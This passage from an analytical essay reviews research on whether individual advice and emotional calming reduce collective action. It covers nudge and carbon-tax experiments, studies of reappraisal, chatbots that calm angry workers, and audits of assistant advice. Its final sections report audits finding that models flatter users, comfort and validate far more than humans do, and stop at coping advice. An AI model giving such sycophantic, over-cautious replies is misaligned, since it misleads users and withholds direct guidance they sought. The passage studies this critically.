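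Chater and Loewenstein worry more that the i-frame draws attention and support away from larger reforms. They argue that people find it hard to see a problem in two ways at once, and that they treat responsibility as a fixed quantity, so blaming individuals more means blaming the system less. People may also stop after taking one step against a threat, because it has already reduced their fear. For example, American farmers who had adapted their methods to climate change were less supportive of government climate policy. But this is only a correlation, and farmers who distrust the government may prefer to adapt on their own.

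The paper's other main argument is that companies promote the i-frame because they expect it to weaken demands for regulation. Its main example is the oil company BP, which began advertising itself as "Beyond Petroleum" in the early 2000s. BP promoted the idea of a personal carbon footprint, the emissions from one person's way of life, and nearly 300,000 people completed its online calculator in 2004. Campaigners, news organizations and governments then made their own calculators. Chater and Loewenstein follow the climate scientist Michael Mann, who argues that oil companies turned to individual responsibility once it became hard to keep denying climate science.

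Behavioral scientists also looked for ways to get households to use less energy, or cleaner energy. In a Swiss trial, an electricity supplier moved customers to a more expensive green tariff unless they objected, and over 85 per cent of them stayed on it for years. But when a household switches, the supplier allots it existing green power, which leaves less for others because the power system does not immediately generate more. The single Saturday overtime shift at the warehouse has the same drawback.

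Retirement saving is a less clear case. Until the 1980s, most American companies offered pensions that paid a predictable amount. Many then replaced them with accounts in which workers save for themselves and bear the investment risk. Half of American families now have no retirement savings, and people close to retirement have a median balance of $21,000. Behavioral scientists attributed the shortfall to people's preference for spending now and recommended automatic enrollment. More workers enrolled where employers offered a plan, but many employers offer none, default contributions are often low, and people withdraw money when they change jobs. In Britain, many workers on low default contributions wrongly believed they had "ticked the pensions box".

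Australia once had lower retirement savings than the United States. It then required employers and employees to contribute and banned most withdrawals, and it now ranks among the countries best prepared for retirement. Chater and Loewenstein argue from this comparison that the American problem lies in the rules, since Australians are presumably no less impatient. However, they found relatively little lobbying against pension reform, though they suspect that the financial industry would resist if reform became popular. Even the BP case shows only what a company promoted, not how many more people would have supported a carbon tax without the calculator.

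### What the critics said

The journal published Chater and Loewenstein's article with responses from other researchers, and the two replied in *Where next for behavioral public policy?*. Michael Hallsworth objected that the distinction between the frames is unclear. Chater and Loewenstein answered that s-frame policies change the rules of a game, while i-frame policies change how people play it. How a policy is classified can depend on which game one means. A ban on cigarette displays is a nudge for smokers, who can still buy cigarettes, but a new rule for shopkeepers.

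Cass Sunstein, who developed the idea of nudging with the economist Richard Thaler, called the argument about corporations a conspiracy theory. Chater and Loewenstein replied that companies can pursue their own interests without a secret plan, and often do so in public. Sunstein also said that he had never seen nudges crowd out reform while working in government, and that behavioral scientists' enthusiasm would not make a list of a hundred reasons why reform fails. Chater and Loewenstein answered that other senior officials had seen it happen, and that their article had never ranked crowding out among the main causes, which makes their claim more plausible but much more modest.

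Many commentators said that governments should use both individual and systemic policies. Chater and Loewenstein agreed, and said the danger arises when people present an individual remedy as an alternative to changing the system. Other commentators proposed a third frame for groups, since popular movements often bring about reforms. Chater and Loewenstein preferred to keep two frames, individual and system, and treat a group as another actor within the system.

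The experiments mostly measure whether individuals support a government policy, which leaves a gap in the evidence about groups like the forty workers, who are trying to change a rule together. Someone can support a law on paid breaks and still refuse to sign the letter, or sign it without caring about the law.

### Nudges and support for a carbon tax

For a long time, critics of nudging had little direct evidence that it crowds out support for other policies. In *The Hidden Cost of Nudging*, David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein recall that Thaler pointed this out in 2017, noting that one commentary's only source was an opinion article, which Loewenstein had co-written. The three then ran six experiments, which they published in 2019 as *Nudging out support for a carbon tax*.

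In the first, 201 people decided whether they would introduce a carbon tax of $40 a ton. Half could choose the tax or nothing. The other half could also choose a nudge that would put households on a renewable electricity plan unless they opted out. Support for the tax was 15 points lower among people offered the nudge, even though they could choose both.

The table gives the main results. Some experiments compared people who considered the tax first with people who considered the nudge first.

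| Policies | Support for the tax, alone or first | Support for the tax, with the nudge or after it |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon tax, green energy nudge | 70% | 55% |
| Carbon tax with costs stressed, green energy nudge | 45% | 26% |
| Carbon tax with costs stressed, retirement nudge | 44% | 44% |
| Carbon tax, green energy nudge (policy-school alumni) | 76% | 59% |
| Social security tax, retirement nudge (policy-school alumni) | 64% | 54% |
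| Carbon tax, green energy nudge (final experiment) | 70% | 60% |
| The same, with a note that the nudge does little | 70% | 72% |

A nudge about retirement left support for the carbon tax unchanged. The nudge therefore had to address the same problem as the tax to have an effect, and the drop in support wasn't simply due to people being unwilling to choose two policies at once. Policy experience did little to prevent the drop. Support for the carbon tax still fell by 17 points among 641 policy-school alumni, more than half of whom had held jobs in which they influenced policy.

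The last two rows suggest that support for the tax falls because people hope the nudge will solve the problem painlessly. The effect disappears when they learn that it can't. Stressing that the government could use the revenue to cut other taxes worked equally well, raising support for the tax to 73 per cent. Neither message reduced support for the nudge, and neither did considering the tax first.

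Some of the drops, including the ten-point ones in the table, were not statistically significant on their own. Across the climate experiments, the pooled effect was 0.30 standard deviations, which researchers usually call small to moderate, and it was clearly above zero. Sunstein's dismissal of such surveys as "unreliable non-evidence" goes too far for randomized experiments with a consistent result, but participants made hypothetical decisions and didn't have to pay the tax or campaign for it. The nudge was also something the government would do, whereas a worker who follows an assistant's budget takes action herself.

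Later work by Hagmann and colleagues is closer to an advice conversation. Chater and Loewenstein describe two experiments from 2023 in which people read about either individual or systemic solutions to climate change, obesity or poor retirement saving. Those who read about individual solutions were more likely to suggest other individual solutions and to hold individuals responsible. They also gave more support to charities that educate people than to charities that lobby for new policy.

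### Counting what one has already done

After the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, Japan shut down most of its reactors, and a national campaign asked households to save electricity. About four years later, Seth Werfel, then a graduate student, surveyed about 12,000 people, according to Stanford University's *Stanford graduate student finds that emphasizing individual solutions to big issues* (2017). Half of them received a checklist for marking the energy-saving actions they had taken. Those who received it were about 13 per cent less likely than the others to support a higher tax on carbon emissions. They also rated individual action as more important than government action, and energy and the environment as lower national priorities.

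Werfel varied only whether people received the checklist. Both groups had presumably saved similar amounts of electricity, so the result shows the effect of counting one's efforts rather than making them. He then sent the checklist to about 200 people who had not received it the first time. Those who ticked the most boxes turned most strongly against government action, but this is weaker evidence than the random comparison because people choose how many boxes to tick.

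Scientific American's *Small Steps to Save Energy Exhaust Political Will for Bigger Actions* adds that some people in the comparison group had read about the campaign without getting the checklist. It also describes a follow-up in which reporting a single easy action, recycling at least one item in the past week, had no statistically clear effect on support for the tax. But people who ticked a box saying recycling was important were 15 per cent less likely to support the tax. Werfel concluded that the surveys made people feel they had done enough. He tested whether the cause was that people felt morally good about themselves, but the results were inconclusive.

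Knook, Dorner and Stahlmann-Brown (2022), in *Priming for individual energy efficiency action crowds out support*, found a similar effect in New Zealand. Landcare Research's *Crowding out* describes the participants as 1,846 people who said they owned lifestyle blocks (small rural properties). Some first read that it is important for individuals to save energy and reduce waste, which lowered their support for climate policy in agriculture. It was less likely to lower support for biodiversity policies, which fits Hagmann's finding that the two remedies have to address the same problem.

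### When individual action builds support

In *Moderating spillover*, Sparkman, Attari and Weber (2021) looked for the limits of Werfel's result. Spillover is the effect of one action on a person's willingness to take or support another, and it can be negative, as in crowding out, or positive. Their first experiment had 3,182 American participants. One group ticked off energy-saving habits on a list of thirteen, another did the same and then wrote about how those habits related to their values, and a third did neither. Everyone then read about a carbon tax. One version emphasized that the tax would cost the average consumer about $60 a month, and the other emphasized that polluting industries would have to pay.

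The checklist alone reduced support for the tax on consumers by 0.16 standard deviations. It had no clear effect on support for the tax on industry, or among people who had also written about their values. People who completed only the checklist were more likely to agree that the consumer tax was unfair because they already did many things to conserve resources. Describing the tax as one on industry rather than consumers had an effect about six times as large as the checklist's, raising support by 0.98 standard deviations among people who got no checklist.

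The second experiment (1,599 people) used only the tax on consumers, with a longer writing task about values, identity and how people in society should behave.

| Group | Share supporting the tax |
|---|---|
| No reflection | 49.8% |
| Checklist only | 45% |
| Checklist and writing task | 57% |

This time the drop after the checklist alone could have been due to chance, but the rise after the writing task was statistically significant. Across the two experiments combined, the checklist alone had a small but probably real negative effect of 0.12 standard deviations. In the first experiment, more than 85 per cent of people in every group said that climate change required both lifestyle and policy changes, so few people turn against government action in principle because they have taken steps such as switching off lights.

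Meta-analyses point in a similar direction. One by Maki and colleagues (2019), which Chater and Loewenstein cite, found that environmentally friendly behavior made people more likely to intend to do more of it, but had small negative effects on their later actions and their support for policy. Zhao and Chen, two of the commentators, cited a later meta-analysis that found no systematic negative spillover between environmental behaviors, and little or no positive spillover. These findings are compatible, because a person can keep recycling and cycling to work while becoming slightly less supportive of an environmental tax.

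Zhao and Chen also mentioned England's charge for plastic bags, which changed shoppers' behavior and increased support for other charges on plastic. The charge is a rule that applies to everyone, as Chater and Loewenstein pointed out, so it is not evidence that individual advice builds support for reform. Rules can also provoke resistance. *An empirically based dynamic approach to sustainable climate policy design* reports that enforced limits on lifestyle drew strong opposition in a survey of 3,306 Germans, even from people willing to adopt the limits voluntarily.

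*Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (Sinclair et al., 2025) compared many ways of encouraging people to act. Exercises in imagining the future were the most effective at motivating both individual actions, such as driving less, and collective ones, such as donating and volunteering. Messages that stressed social relevance were best at getting people to share news articles and petitions. Information about how much an action helps the environment made the action seem more worthwhile but did not reliably lead people to act. The study shows that the same exercise can encourage both individual and collective action, but it was not designed to test whether individual action displaces collective action.

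### When individual advice displaces collective remedies

Across these experiments, an individual remedy is most likely to crowd out support for a collective one when it seems to solve the same problem and the collective one would require a sacrifice from the person. Prompting people to add up their past efforts makes this more likely, while reminding them why they made those efforts makes it less likely. Raimi (2021), in *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support*, therefore recommends presenting individual actions as steps towards a larger goal.

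Suppose an assistant gives the warehouse worker a budget that saves her one hour's pay a week. If the assistant also mentions that she is still short by an hour and a half's pay, she has less reason to think the problem is solved. If it congratulates her on what she has already cut back, the reply resembles Werfel's checklist. If it asks why she is cutting back and whether her colleagues are doing the same, the reply is closer to Sparkman's writing task, although none of these studies tested those questions.

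The warehouse differs from climate change in the personal risk of acting collectively and in how well individual remedies can work. The company would pay for the breaks, as with the tax on industry, so crowding out should be weaker on that count. But the worker may fear for her job if she signs a letter, a risk that people don't take by answering a survey about a carbon tax. An individual remedy can also solve the problem completely for one worker. No household can stop climate change by switching off lights, so honest information about the remedy's limits restores support for the tax. The worker who gets the Saturday overtime shift, however, has replaced her lost pay. An accurate account of her own finances would give her no reason to join the others, and to give her one, the assistant would have to mention the thirty-nine colleagues who are still short.

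The experiments also allow a rough estimate of how many participants organizers might lose. In Sparkman's second experiment, support fell by about a tenth after the checklist, from 49.8 to 45 per cent. The largest drop in the first table, from 45 to 26 per cent, was about two-fifths. In the earlier example, 150,000 people received individualizing replies, and each started with a 3 per cent chance of joining a collective effort. If that chance fell by the same proportions, organizers would lose between about 430 and 1,900 participants, a range that includes the example's invented figure of 1,500. But this assumes that participation would fall as much as the survey answers did. Given the weaker correlations for behavior in van Zomeren's review, the true losses could easily be smaller.

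## Studies of whether feeling better reduces political action

An individual remedy can weaken support for a collective one by making a problem seem solved. Advice could also weaken that support by calming people down. The warehouse worker may still be losing two and a half hours' pay each week and hold management responsible, yet feel too calm to act. Psychologists have studied this possibility mainly among American voters since the 2016 election. More recently, researchers have tested how well chatbots calm people who are angry about work.

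### Anger and reappraisal

People usually get angry when they think that someone has wronged them and could have done otherwise, and anger makes them more willing to confront whoever they blame. A review by van Zomeren found that anger also predicts collective action. *Using Reappraisal to Regulate Negative Emotion After the 2016 U.S. Presidential Election* (Ford, Feinberg and colleagues, 2018) describes other studies with similar results. In one laboratory study, people who reacted more strongly to an injustice were more likely to sign a petition against it. In field studies, people with stronger negative emotions were more willing to attend rallies and to give time or money.

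Fear and sadness can also lead to action, depending on what people are afraid of or sad about. A worker who fears further cuts by management has a reason to sign the joint letter, while one who fears dismissal has a reason not to. Calming a worker could therefore make her either less or more likely to sign, depending on which she fears.

Cognitive reappraisal changes a feeling by changing the thought behind it. The worker might tell herself that two and a half hours' pay is not much, which makes the injury seem smaller, or that the company has had a bad year, which makes management seem less to blame. In Felstiner and his colleagues' terms, she moves back from blaming, or even from naming. But thinking that the cut will finally get her colleagues talking to each other might cheer her up just as much and make her more likely to act. Similarly, Brett Ford, the psychologist who led the 2018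 research, says in the University of Toronto's *Too upset to stay engaged?* that some people may comfort themselves with the thought of finding a like-minded community to get through a difficult time with.

### Clinton voters after the 2016 election

Ford and colleagues ran six studies with 1,552 people who had voted for Hillary Clinton against Donald Trump. In Studies 1a and 1b, people reported how much they had dealt with her loss by using reappraisal, which means trying to see events in less negative terms. In Studies 2a and 2b, people watched three minutes of news footage of Trump, then reported how they felt, how well they had managed to reappraise, and what political action they planned for the rest of 2017. In Studies 3a and 3b, people watched a two-minute clip about Trump's first hundred days. The researchers told a random half to reappraise while watching and the rest to let themselves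 feel whatever they felt.

Study 1a counted protests, donations and volunteering as political action. The later studies added milder activities, such as posting and talking about politics.

| Study | Participants | What the study compared | Negative emotion | Political action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 140 students | More and less reappraisal since the election | – | −0.27 |
| 1b | 222 online workers | The same, with planned action | – | −0.15 |
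| 1b, follow-up | 145 of the same people | The same, with action reported in January | – | −0.09* |
| 2a | 285 online workers | More and less successful reappraisal of a news clip | −0.32 | −0.28 |
| 2b | 305 online workers | The same | −0.15 | −0.22 |
| 3a | 305 online workers | Random instruction to reappraise or not | −0.30 | +0.12* |
| 3b | 295 online workers | The same, with revised instructions | −0.31 | +0.03* |

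*Not statistically significant. The first five rows give coefficients that can be read like correlations. The last two give differences between groups, measured in standard deviations.

In the first five rows, people who reappraised more were less politically active, though the link in the January follow-up was weak enough to be due to chance. A second analysis of the follow-up, better suited to data in which many people have done nothing, found a clear link. In study 1b, people's plans correlated fairly well (0.64) with what they later reported doing, so the intentions in the other studies are a reasonable guide to what people would have reported later.

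These findings do not show that reappraisal caused the inactivity. A Clinton voter who was only mildly disappointed would find it easier to think of the result in neutral terms, and would also have less reason to march. Adjusting for political identity reduced the average link across the six studies from −0.21 to −0.16, but the researchers did not measure how upset people were before they began to reappraise.

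The two experiments avoid this problem because the researchers decided at random who would be told to reappraise. The instructions lowered negative emotion by about 0.3 standard deviations. Across the two experiments combined, people who received them planned about 0.07 standard deviations more political action than people who did not, a difference that could easily be chance (95 per cent confidence interval from 0.09 less to 0.23 more). The instructions are therefore unlikely to have discouraged action much, although a small reduction is possible.

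Ford and colleagues nevertheless conclude that reappraisal can hinder action, because they found an indirect effect. In study 3a, reappraisal lowered negative emotion by 0.30 standard deviations, and people with less negative emotion planned less action (coefficient about 0.3). Multiplying the two gives a fall in planned action of 0.09. Since planned action rose by 0.12, the instructions to reappraise must also have raised it by about 0.21 in some other way. They suggest that some people may have resented the instructions, or wanted to prove they were still good, politically active citizens.

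A simpler possibility is that reappraisal caused no hidden loss of political action. The researchers assigned reappraisal at random but could not assign emotion at random, so the estimated link between emotion and action is still a correlation. People who care more about politics may be both angrier and more active, in which case calming them would not necessarily make them less active.

The experiments also resemble advice from an assistant more closely than the correlational studies do, because experimenters and assistants both prompt people to reappraise their situation. The resemblance is imperfect because a worker who has asked for help may resent a suggestion less than a participant resents an instruction.

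Bargaining games give clearer evidence that reappraisal can change behavior. In one that Ford and colleagues cite, players who followed instructions to reappraise accepted unfair take-it-or-leave-it offers more often. In a related game, the players making the offers reappraised, felt less guilty, and so treated others less fairly. Reappraisal might make it easier for a manager to take away a worker's paid breaks and for the worker to accept the loss.

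### Everyday political news

Ford and other colleagues later studied supporters of both main parties on ordinary days in *The Political is Personal* (2023). Two groups of Americans filled in a short survey each evening, one for two weeks in the winter of 2017–18 and the other for three weeks during the Trump impeachment inquiry of November 2019. They described a political event they had been thinking about, then rated their feelings, how well they had managed those feelings, their well-being and their motivation to take political action. Because each person answered many times, the researchers could compare the same person's answers on different days. Stable differences between people, such as a lifelong interest in politics, can't explain changes in one person's answers from day to day.

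The diaries show a small trade-off between well-being and action. In 2019, participants completed 12,790 evening surveys, with the main ratings on a scale from 0 to 6. When someone's success at reappraisal was one point higher than usual, their psychological well-being was 0.04 points higher and their motivation to act was 0.02 points lower. Distraction (turning one's attention to something else) showed a similar pattern, with well-being 0.04 points higher and motivation 0.03 points lower. The links with motivation were stronger in the earlier diary, at −0.07 for reappraisal and −0.10 for distraction. These correlations may not be causal, because a quiet day in politics is easier to cope with and also gives people less to protest about.

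In one contrary result from 2019, Democrats who were generally better at reappraisal were more motivated to act, by 0.13 points for each point of success, after controlling for their other strategies. This may be due to chance, given the many subgroup comparisons, but it is what one would expect if reappraisal helped people stay involved longer.

Acceptance, which means letting oneself have a feeling without judging it or trying to change it, came closest to avoiding the trade-off. In the 2019 diary study, people had slightly better psychological well-being on days when they were more successful at acceptance, and their motivation to act did not clearly change. Their negative emotions did not clearly change either, so acceptance may have preserved their motivation because it did not reduce their anger.

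In the first of two experiments from the same project, researchers randomly assigned 922 people to watch either political news or a neutral clip. The news made people more upset and more motivated to act, whether they were Democrats, Republicans or neither. But they may have become more motivated for reasons other than being upset, because the news also reminded them of something to act on.

In the second experiment, 1,277 people received instructions to use reappraisal, distraction or acceptance, or no such instructions, before watching political news. All three strategies reduced negative emotion, though acceptance did not clearly reduce worry. The researchers again estimated how each strategy affected action indirectly, by changing emotion. The estimated reduction in action was smaller for acceptance than for the other two strategies, but mostly still present. As with the Clinton voters,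 these estimates rely on a correlation between emotion and action. Depending on the emotion, that correlation was 0.32 to 0.41 for general motivation and 0.22 to 0.32 for how likely people thought they were to take collective action.

*Political Is Personal* (Bao, Duker and Ashokkumar, 2026), by a separate team, surveyed 1,188 people five times during the 2024 presidential election and found a similar pattern. People who managed their emotions successfully felt better but intended to take less political action. This was also a correlation.

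### Chatbots that calm workers down

*Managing Anger*, by Li and Shih, tested whether a chatbot can calm angry people. They preregistered the experiment, publishing its design and planned analysis in advance. The 1,208 participants were employed adults in the United States. Each wrote at least 80 words about a recent event at work that had made them angry, then exchanged five rounds of messages with a supposed expert in managing emotions. The researchers told some participants that the expert was an AI chatbot and others that she was a woman called Emily Carter, with an invented LinkedIn profile. In fact, everyone talked to GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024.

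The researchers instructed the model to help people reinterpret what had happened. For example, if a colleague had made someone angry, the model might suggest that the colleague had personal problems and needed support. For two of the four groups, the model also had to validate people's emotions by acknowledging them and claiming to share them. Overall, anger fell from 5.31 to 4.10 on a scale from 1 to 7, so people were typically still moderately angry afterwards. The table shows the average change in each group.

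| Who participants thought they were talking to | Reappraisal only | Reappraisal with validation |
|---|---|---|
| AI chatbot | −0.92 | −1.18 |
| Human expert | −1.24 | −1.49 |

A chatbot that told people their anger made sense reduced that anger by a quarter of a point more than one that only offered another way to see the event. A reply can therefore agree with the warehouse worker that the cut is unfair and still make her less angry about it.

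The study had no group without a conversation, so some of the fall in anger might have happened anyway, because time passed, people had just written about the event, or they gave the answer they thought the researchers wanted. The comparisons between groups are more reliable. However, the researchers excluded 87 people who did not believe their supposedly human partner was human, which makes the human and AI groups less comparable.

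Li and Shih measured people's anger, mood and opinions of their partner, but not whether anyone planned to complain, talk to colleagues or organize. Participants could choose any event that had made them angry, and the thought that the other person may be having a hard time fits anger at a rude colleague better than anger at a new pay rule. The model was instructed to calm people, so the experiment doesn't show how often assistants use such therapeutic wording by default.

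An earlier study had a better comparison. In *AI as your ally*, Hu and colleagues (2024) asked 150 people to vent once to a chatbot and once in a journal, a week apart. The chatbot reduced anger, frustration and fear more than the journal did, so putting a complaint into words does not fully explain the effect. But people did not feel more supported or less lonely after using the chatbot. This study, too, measured feelings, not whether people then did less about their complaints.

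People may also find it easier to take a complaint to an AI than to a person. *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines* (Raveendhran and Foulk, 2026) reports six studies of support after minor slights, such as a rude remark, with a total of 3,341 employed Americans. In the first three, people were less afraid of being judged when the support came from AI rather than a human, and this improved their well-being. The researchers measured well-being immediately afterwards, so the benefit may not have lasted. If being less afraid of judgment leads the warehouse worker to confide in an assistant instead of a colleague, the colleague never finds out that she is angry too, though none of the six studies tested this.

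### Complaining to colleagues

Talking to colleagues also has drawbacks. The University of Georgia's *Why venting at work just makes you angrier* describes a survey of bus drivers and a laboratory experiment. Drivers who talked to co-workers about unfair treatment by a supervisor were angrier and less hopeful about the future. The survey alone can't show that talking caused this, because drivers with the worst supervisors presumably had the most to talk about.

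In the experiment, testers treated one of two friends unfairly, for instance by marking her correct answers wrong. The researchers had trained the other friend either to reframe the incident in conversation or to avoid doing so. People whose friend reframed it had fewer negative feelings towards the testers and were much more likely to do them a favor afterwards by helping clean up.

Jessica Rodell, one of the researchers, recommends that colleagues say things like "maybe your boss was just having a bad day". That is often sensible when a supervisor has been rude. An organizer, though, would see that the people in the experiment ended up doing a favor for those who had cheated them. The result is also stronger evidence than most of the political studies, because the researchers recorded what people did and not only what they intended to do.

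The bus drivers' loss of hope matters because people are more likely to join a collective effort if they believe it can succeed. An evening of complaints in the canteen might leave the forty workers angrier but also more convinced that nothing will change. The women in Hanisch's groups went beyond venting by comparing their stories and looking for a common cause. A shop steward could do something similar by describing how workers at another warehouse got their paid breaks back. Organizers lose more if an assistant's calming reply replaces that conversation than if it replaces an hour of grumbling.

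### When distress prevents action

Relief might also restore people's capacity to act. Depression can take away the energy, concentration and belief in their own efforts that help people organize a petition. *Depression and Political Participation* (Ojeda, 2015) found that people voted less and took part less in other ways as their depressed mood became more severe. Some of the data followed people from adolescence into young adulthood, which helps establish that the low mood came first. *Democracy and Depression* (Landwehr and Ojeda, 2021) found a similar link in surveys from many countries. But poverty or illness could make people both depressed and inactive, and neither study shows that treating depression brings people back to politics.

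These findings fit the research on anger if different feelings have different effects. Anger at management may move the worker to sign the letter, while exhaustion and hopelessness may stop her. A reply that helps her sleep and believe the letter is worth a try could make her more likely to act, while one that persuades her the cut is not so bad could make her less likely to, even if both improve her mood equally.

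Most of the experiments measured intentions a few minutes after a short clip, but a union drive can last for months. Ford told the University of Toronto that students affected by the school shooting in Parkland, Florida, said they wanted to stay angry so they would keep campaigning for gun control. She added that staying angry for a long time is a heavy burden. Li and Shih review research that links anger carried home from work with worse sleep. They also cite a study of 3,852 participants which found that people tend to see employees who express anger as less competent and lower in status, which could make an angry organizer less persuasive.

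But calming down is not always healthier for the individual. Ford and colleagues cite research in which successful reappraisal was associated with worse psychological health among people whose stress came from things they could control. Changing the situation might have helped them more. The warehouse workers' case is harder to classify because the forty of them might be able to reverse the cut together, but probably none of them could do it alone.

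### From less anger to less action

The argument that assistants reduce political action by calming people combines the claims that conversations with AI lower anger and that lower anger reduces action. Researchers have tested these claims separately, with different people and different complaints. None of these studies had people discuss a shared grievance with an AI and then measured whether they acted on it, so the combined argument is an inference.

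Li and Shih found that anger fell by 0.92 to 1.18 points, or about 0.7 to 0.9 standard deviations, among people who knew they were talking to an AI. In the four news-clip studies by Ford and colleagues, people whose anger was one standard deviation higher planned about 0.26 standard deviations more action. Multiplying these figures gives a rough prediction that the conversation with the AI would reduce planned action by about 0.2 standard deviations, but this inference could be unreliable.

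The estimate of 0.2 assumes that the chatbot caused the whole fall in anger and that anger caused the whole difference in planned action. For the two experiments with Clinton voters, the same method predicts that the instructions to reappraise would reduce planned action by 0.06 to 0.09 standard deviations, but planned action stayed the same or rose slightly. For a single conversation, the estimate is therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

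## Audits of what assistants advise and what causes they name

Li and Shih instructed their chatbot to calm people down, but a worker who types a complaint into an assistant gets its default reply. Researchers study default replies with audits, in which they send many prompts to models and measure the answers without observing any users. An audit can therefore show what an assistant tends to advise, but not whether anyone follows the advice.

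Most audits of advice cover relationships and other private troubles. Audits on social problems look at which causes models name and which policies they favor, and one tests whether models help people organize. None of these audits classifies advice about pay, rent or debt as individual or collective, so any conclusion about the warehouse has to be inferred from audits of related subjects.

### Relationship advice

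For *Recognition Without Authorization*, Tom van Nuenen, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, compared advice from four models with advice from Reddit, a site where users vote on one another's comments. He took 11,565 posts written between October 2025 and January 2026 on a forum about relationships, and sent the text of each to the models with no instructions. He compared their replies with the post's highest-voted comment of reasonable length.

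He measured the differences by counting words. One list contains words about ending a relationship, such as "leave", "divorce" and "walk away". Another contains words about continuing it, such as "communicate", "forgive" and "compromise". The leave ratio is

*leave words ÷ (leave words + stay words)*

so a text with three leave words and one stay word scores 0.75. The certainty ratio works the same way, with words such as "definitely" on one side and "might" on the other. Van Nuenen also counted therapy words, such as "boundaries", "healing" and "self-care", per 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Finally, he compared phrases that give someone permission to act, such as "you can leave", with phrases that only affirm her worth or feelings, such as "you deserve better".

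| Measure | Top Reddit comment | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | DeepSeek v3.2 | Ministral 8B | GPT-4.1-nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave ratio | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Certainty ratio | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Therapy words per 1,000 tokens | 2.4 | 4.8 | 4.7 | 9.5 | 11.0 |
| Action phrases to validation phrases | 5:1 | 0.3:1 | 0.4:1 | 0.2:1 | 0.2:1 |
| Leave ratio on 153 high-consensus posts | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.37 |

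Reddit comments contained about five phrases that permitted action for every one that only validated, while the models' replies contained roughly one that permitted action for every four that only validated.

One woman wrote that her husband monitored her phone and had started timing her at the grocery store. The top Reddit commenter called this controlling, told her she was allowed to have friends, and advised her to plan her exit. GPT-4.1-nano called her frustration understandable and suggested a conversation about boundaries and perhaps couples counseling. Across the whole set, the models differed from Reddit users much more in what they recommended than in whether they recognized a problem. They used terms such as "red flag" and "gaslighting" about as often.

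The therapy language also turned up in answers about money. When someone asked how to split the rent with a partner who earned more, the top Reddit comment suggested dividing it in proportion to income. A model advised the writer to "honor your own boundaries around financial security" and stay open to the partner's view. Reddit users used such language mainly for emotional problems, while the models used it fairly evenly across topics. A reply in this style to the warehouse worker might treat the lost pay as a difficulty in her relationship with her manager.

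Suggestions to consider the other person's perspective also appeared more often in the models' advice than in Reddit users' advice, 10 times as often for GPT-4.1-nano and 32 times for Ministral. These multiples are large because Reddit users almost never made such suggestions. Even Ministral's advice contained only about one such phrase per 3,000 characters.

The last row of the table covers 153 posts on which at least 70 per cent of the qualifying comments leaned towards leaving, mostly because of abuse, infidelity or threats to safety. The models' average leave ratio rose from 0.30 on all posts to 0.46 on these, and was about half the human figure both times. So the models do respond to clearer cases, but from a more cautious starting point. Van Nuenen notes that the gap between people and models was widest on these posts, and concludes that the models have a ceiling on direct advice however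 clear the case is. His figures don't support a conclusion that strong, partly because he chose the posts on which people recommended leaving, which raises the human figure by design.

He makes a more convincing comparison using the 891 posts that all four models classified as involving some kind of harm, such as controlling behavior. The models' leave ratio on those posts was 0.39, compared with 0.64 for Reddit, so a failure to notice the harm can't explain their caution.

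Van Nuenen used small, cheap models, and the most capable assistants may advise differently. He also picked the forum because its voters reward blunt and confident answers. A sister or a friend would probably be more careful than the top comment, so the gap between an assistant's advice and the advice people would otherwise get is probably smaller than it appears in the table. Word counts are also crude, since "don't leave him" adds to the leave count. But two people who read 50 pairs of replies almost always agreed about which was more direct or more therapeutic, and they judged the model's reply more therapeutic in 96 per cent of the pairs.

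The leave ratio is a poor guide to how assistants would handle the warehouse worker's collective grievance, mainly because leaving is an individual remedy. If Reddit users told her to quit, the other thirty-nine workers would still lose their pay. Advice to "communicate" might help the group more, if she followed it by talking to her colleagues. The assistants' therapy language and infrequent permission to act are more relevant, because both could discourage her from signing a letter as easily as they could discourage a wife from leaving her husband.

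### Coping advice and flattery

*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured coping advice more directly. Sycophancy in a language model usually means agreeing with a user's false belief. Cheng and her colleagues broadened the term to cover advice, which often has no correct answer to compare with. They define social sycophancy as protecting a user's "face" too much, using the sociologist Erving Goffman's word for the self-image a person tries to keep up in front of others. A reply can do this by comforting or praising the user, or by avoiding anything that might feel like an order or a challenge.

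The ELEPHANT test uses 3,027 personal questions that people had already answered, mostly on Reddit. Researchers put the questions to eight models from 2024 and early 2025. One of them, GPT-4o, then labeled all the answers, including its own. It matched the majority view of three human readers on 83 to 91 per cent of a sample, depending on the label.

| What the answer does | Human answers | Average across models |
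|---|---|---|
| Comforts the person | 22% | 76% |
| Suggests instead of telling | 20% | 87% |
| Offers only coping or reflection | 17% | 53% |
| Accepts the question's premise | 60% | 90% |

Of the measures used in the audits, the one in the third row is closest to individual coping. It covers advice that leaves the person's situation materially unchanged, such as breathing exercises for someone in a toxic relationship. The two percentages imply that a model's answer stopped at coping when the human one went further on at least 36 per cent of the questions (53 − 17) and at most 53 per cent.

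The earlier calculation used an invented figure, that half of those who asked an assistant got a more individual answer than they would have had elsewhere. If we replace that half with this range of 36 to 53 per cent and keep the other invented figures, organizers would lose between 1,080 and 1,590 participants instead of 1,500. The invented half was therefore not wildly off for personal questions answered by strangers online. But those questions were about romance, exhaustion, loneliness, identity and despair. The models gave the most coping advice on romance, so they might give less on a question about unpaid breaks.

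The labeling rule would also need changing before anyone used it on workplace complaints. The instructions to GPT-4o listed open communication and seeking support from friends as examples of indirect advice, alongside mindfulness and journaling. That makes sense when a person needs to end a relationship. But the forty workers would start a joint letter by talking to each other, and the rule could label "ask your colleagues what they think" as indirect advice, the same as a breathing exercise.

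In an appendix, Cheng and colleagues analysed the content of the advice using typical phrases on four subjects: self-care, professional help, talking openly, and deep breathing or mindfulness. A program converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and calculated how close it was to each subject. The models' answers were closer to all four than the human answers were. Of the models, Mistral's were the closest and Gemini the least close. None of the subjects covered joining with others, so the analysis can't show whether people recommended that more often than the models did. "Professional help" also included legal advice, which for the warehouse worker could be the first step towards an individual claim.

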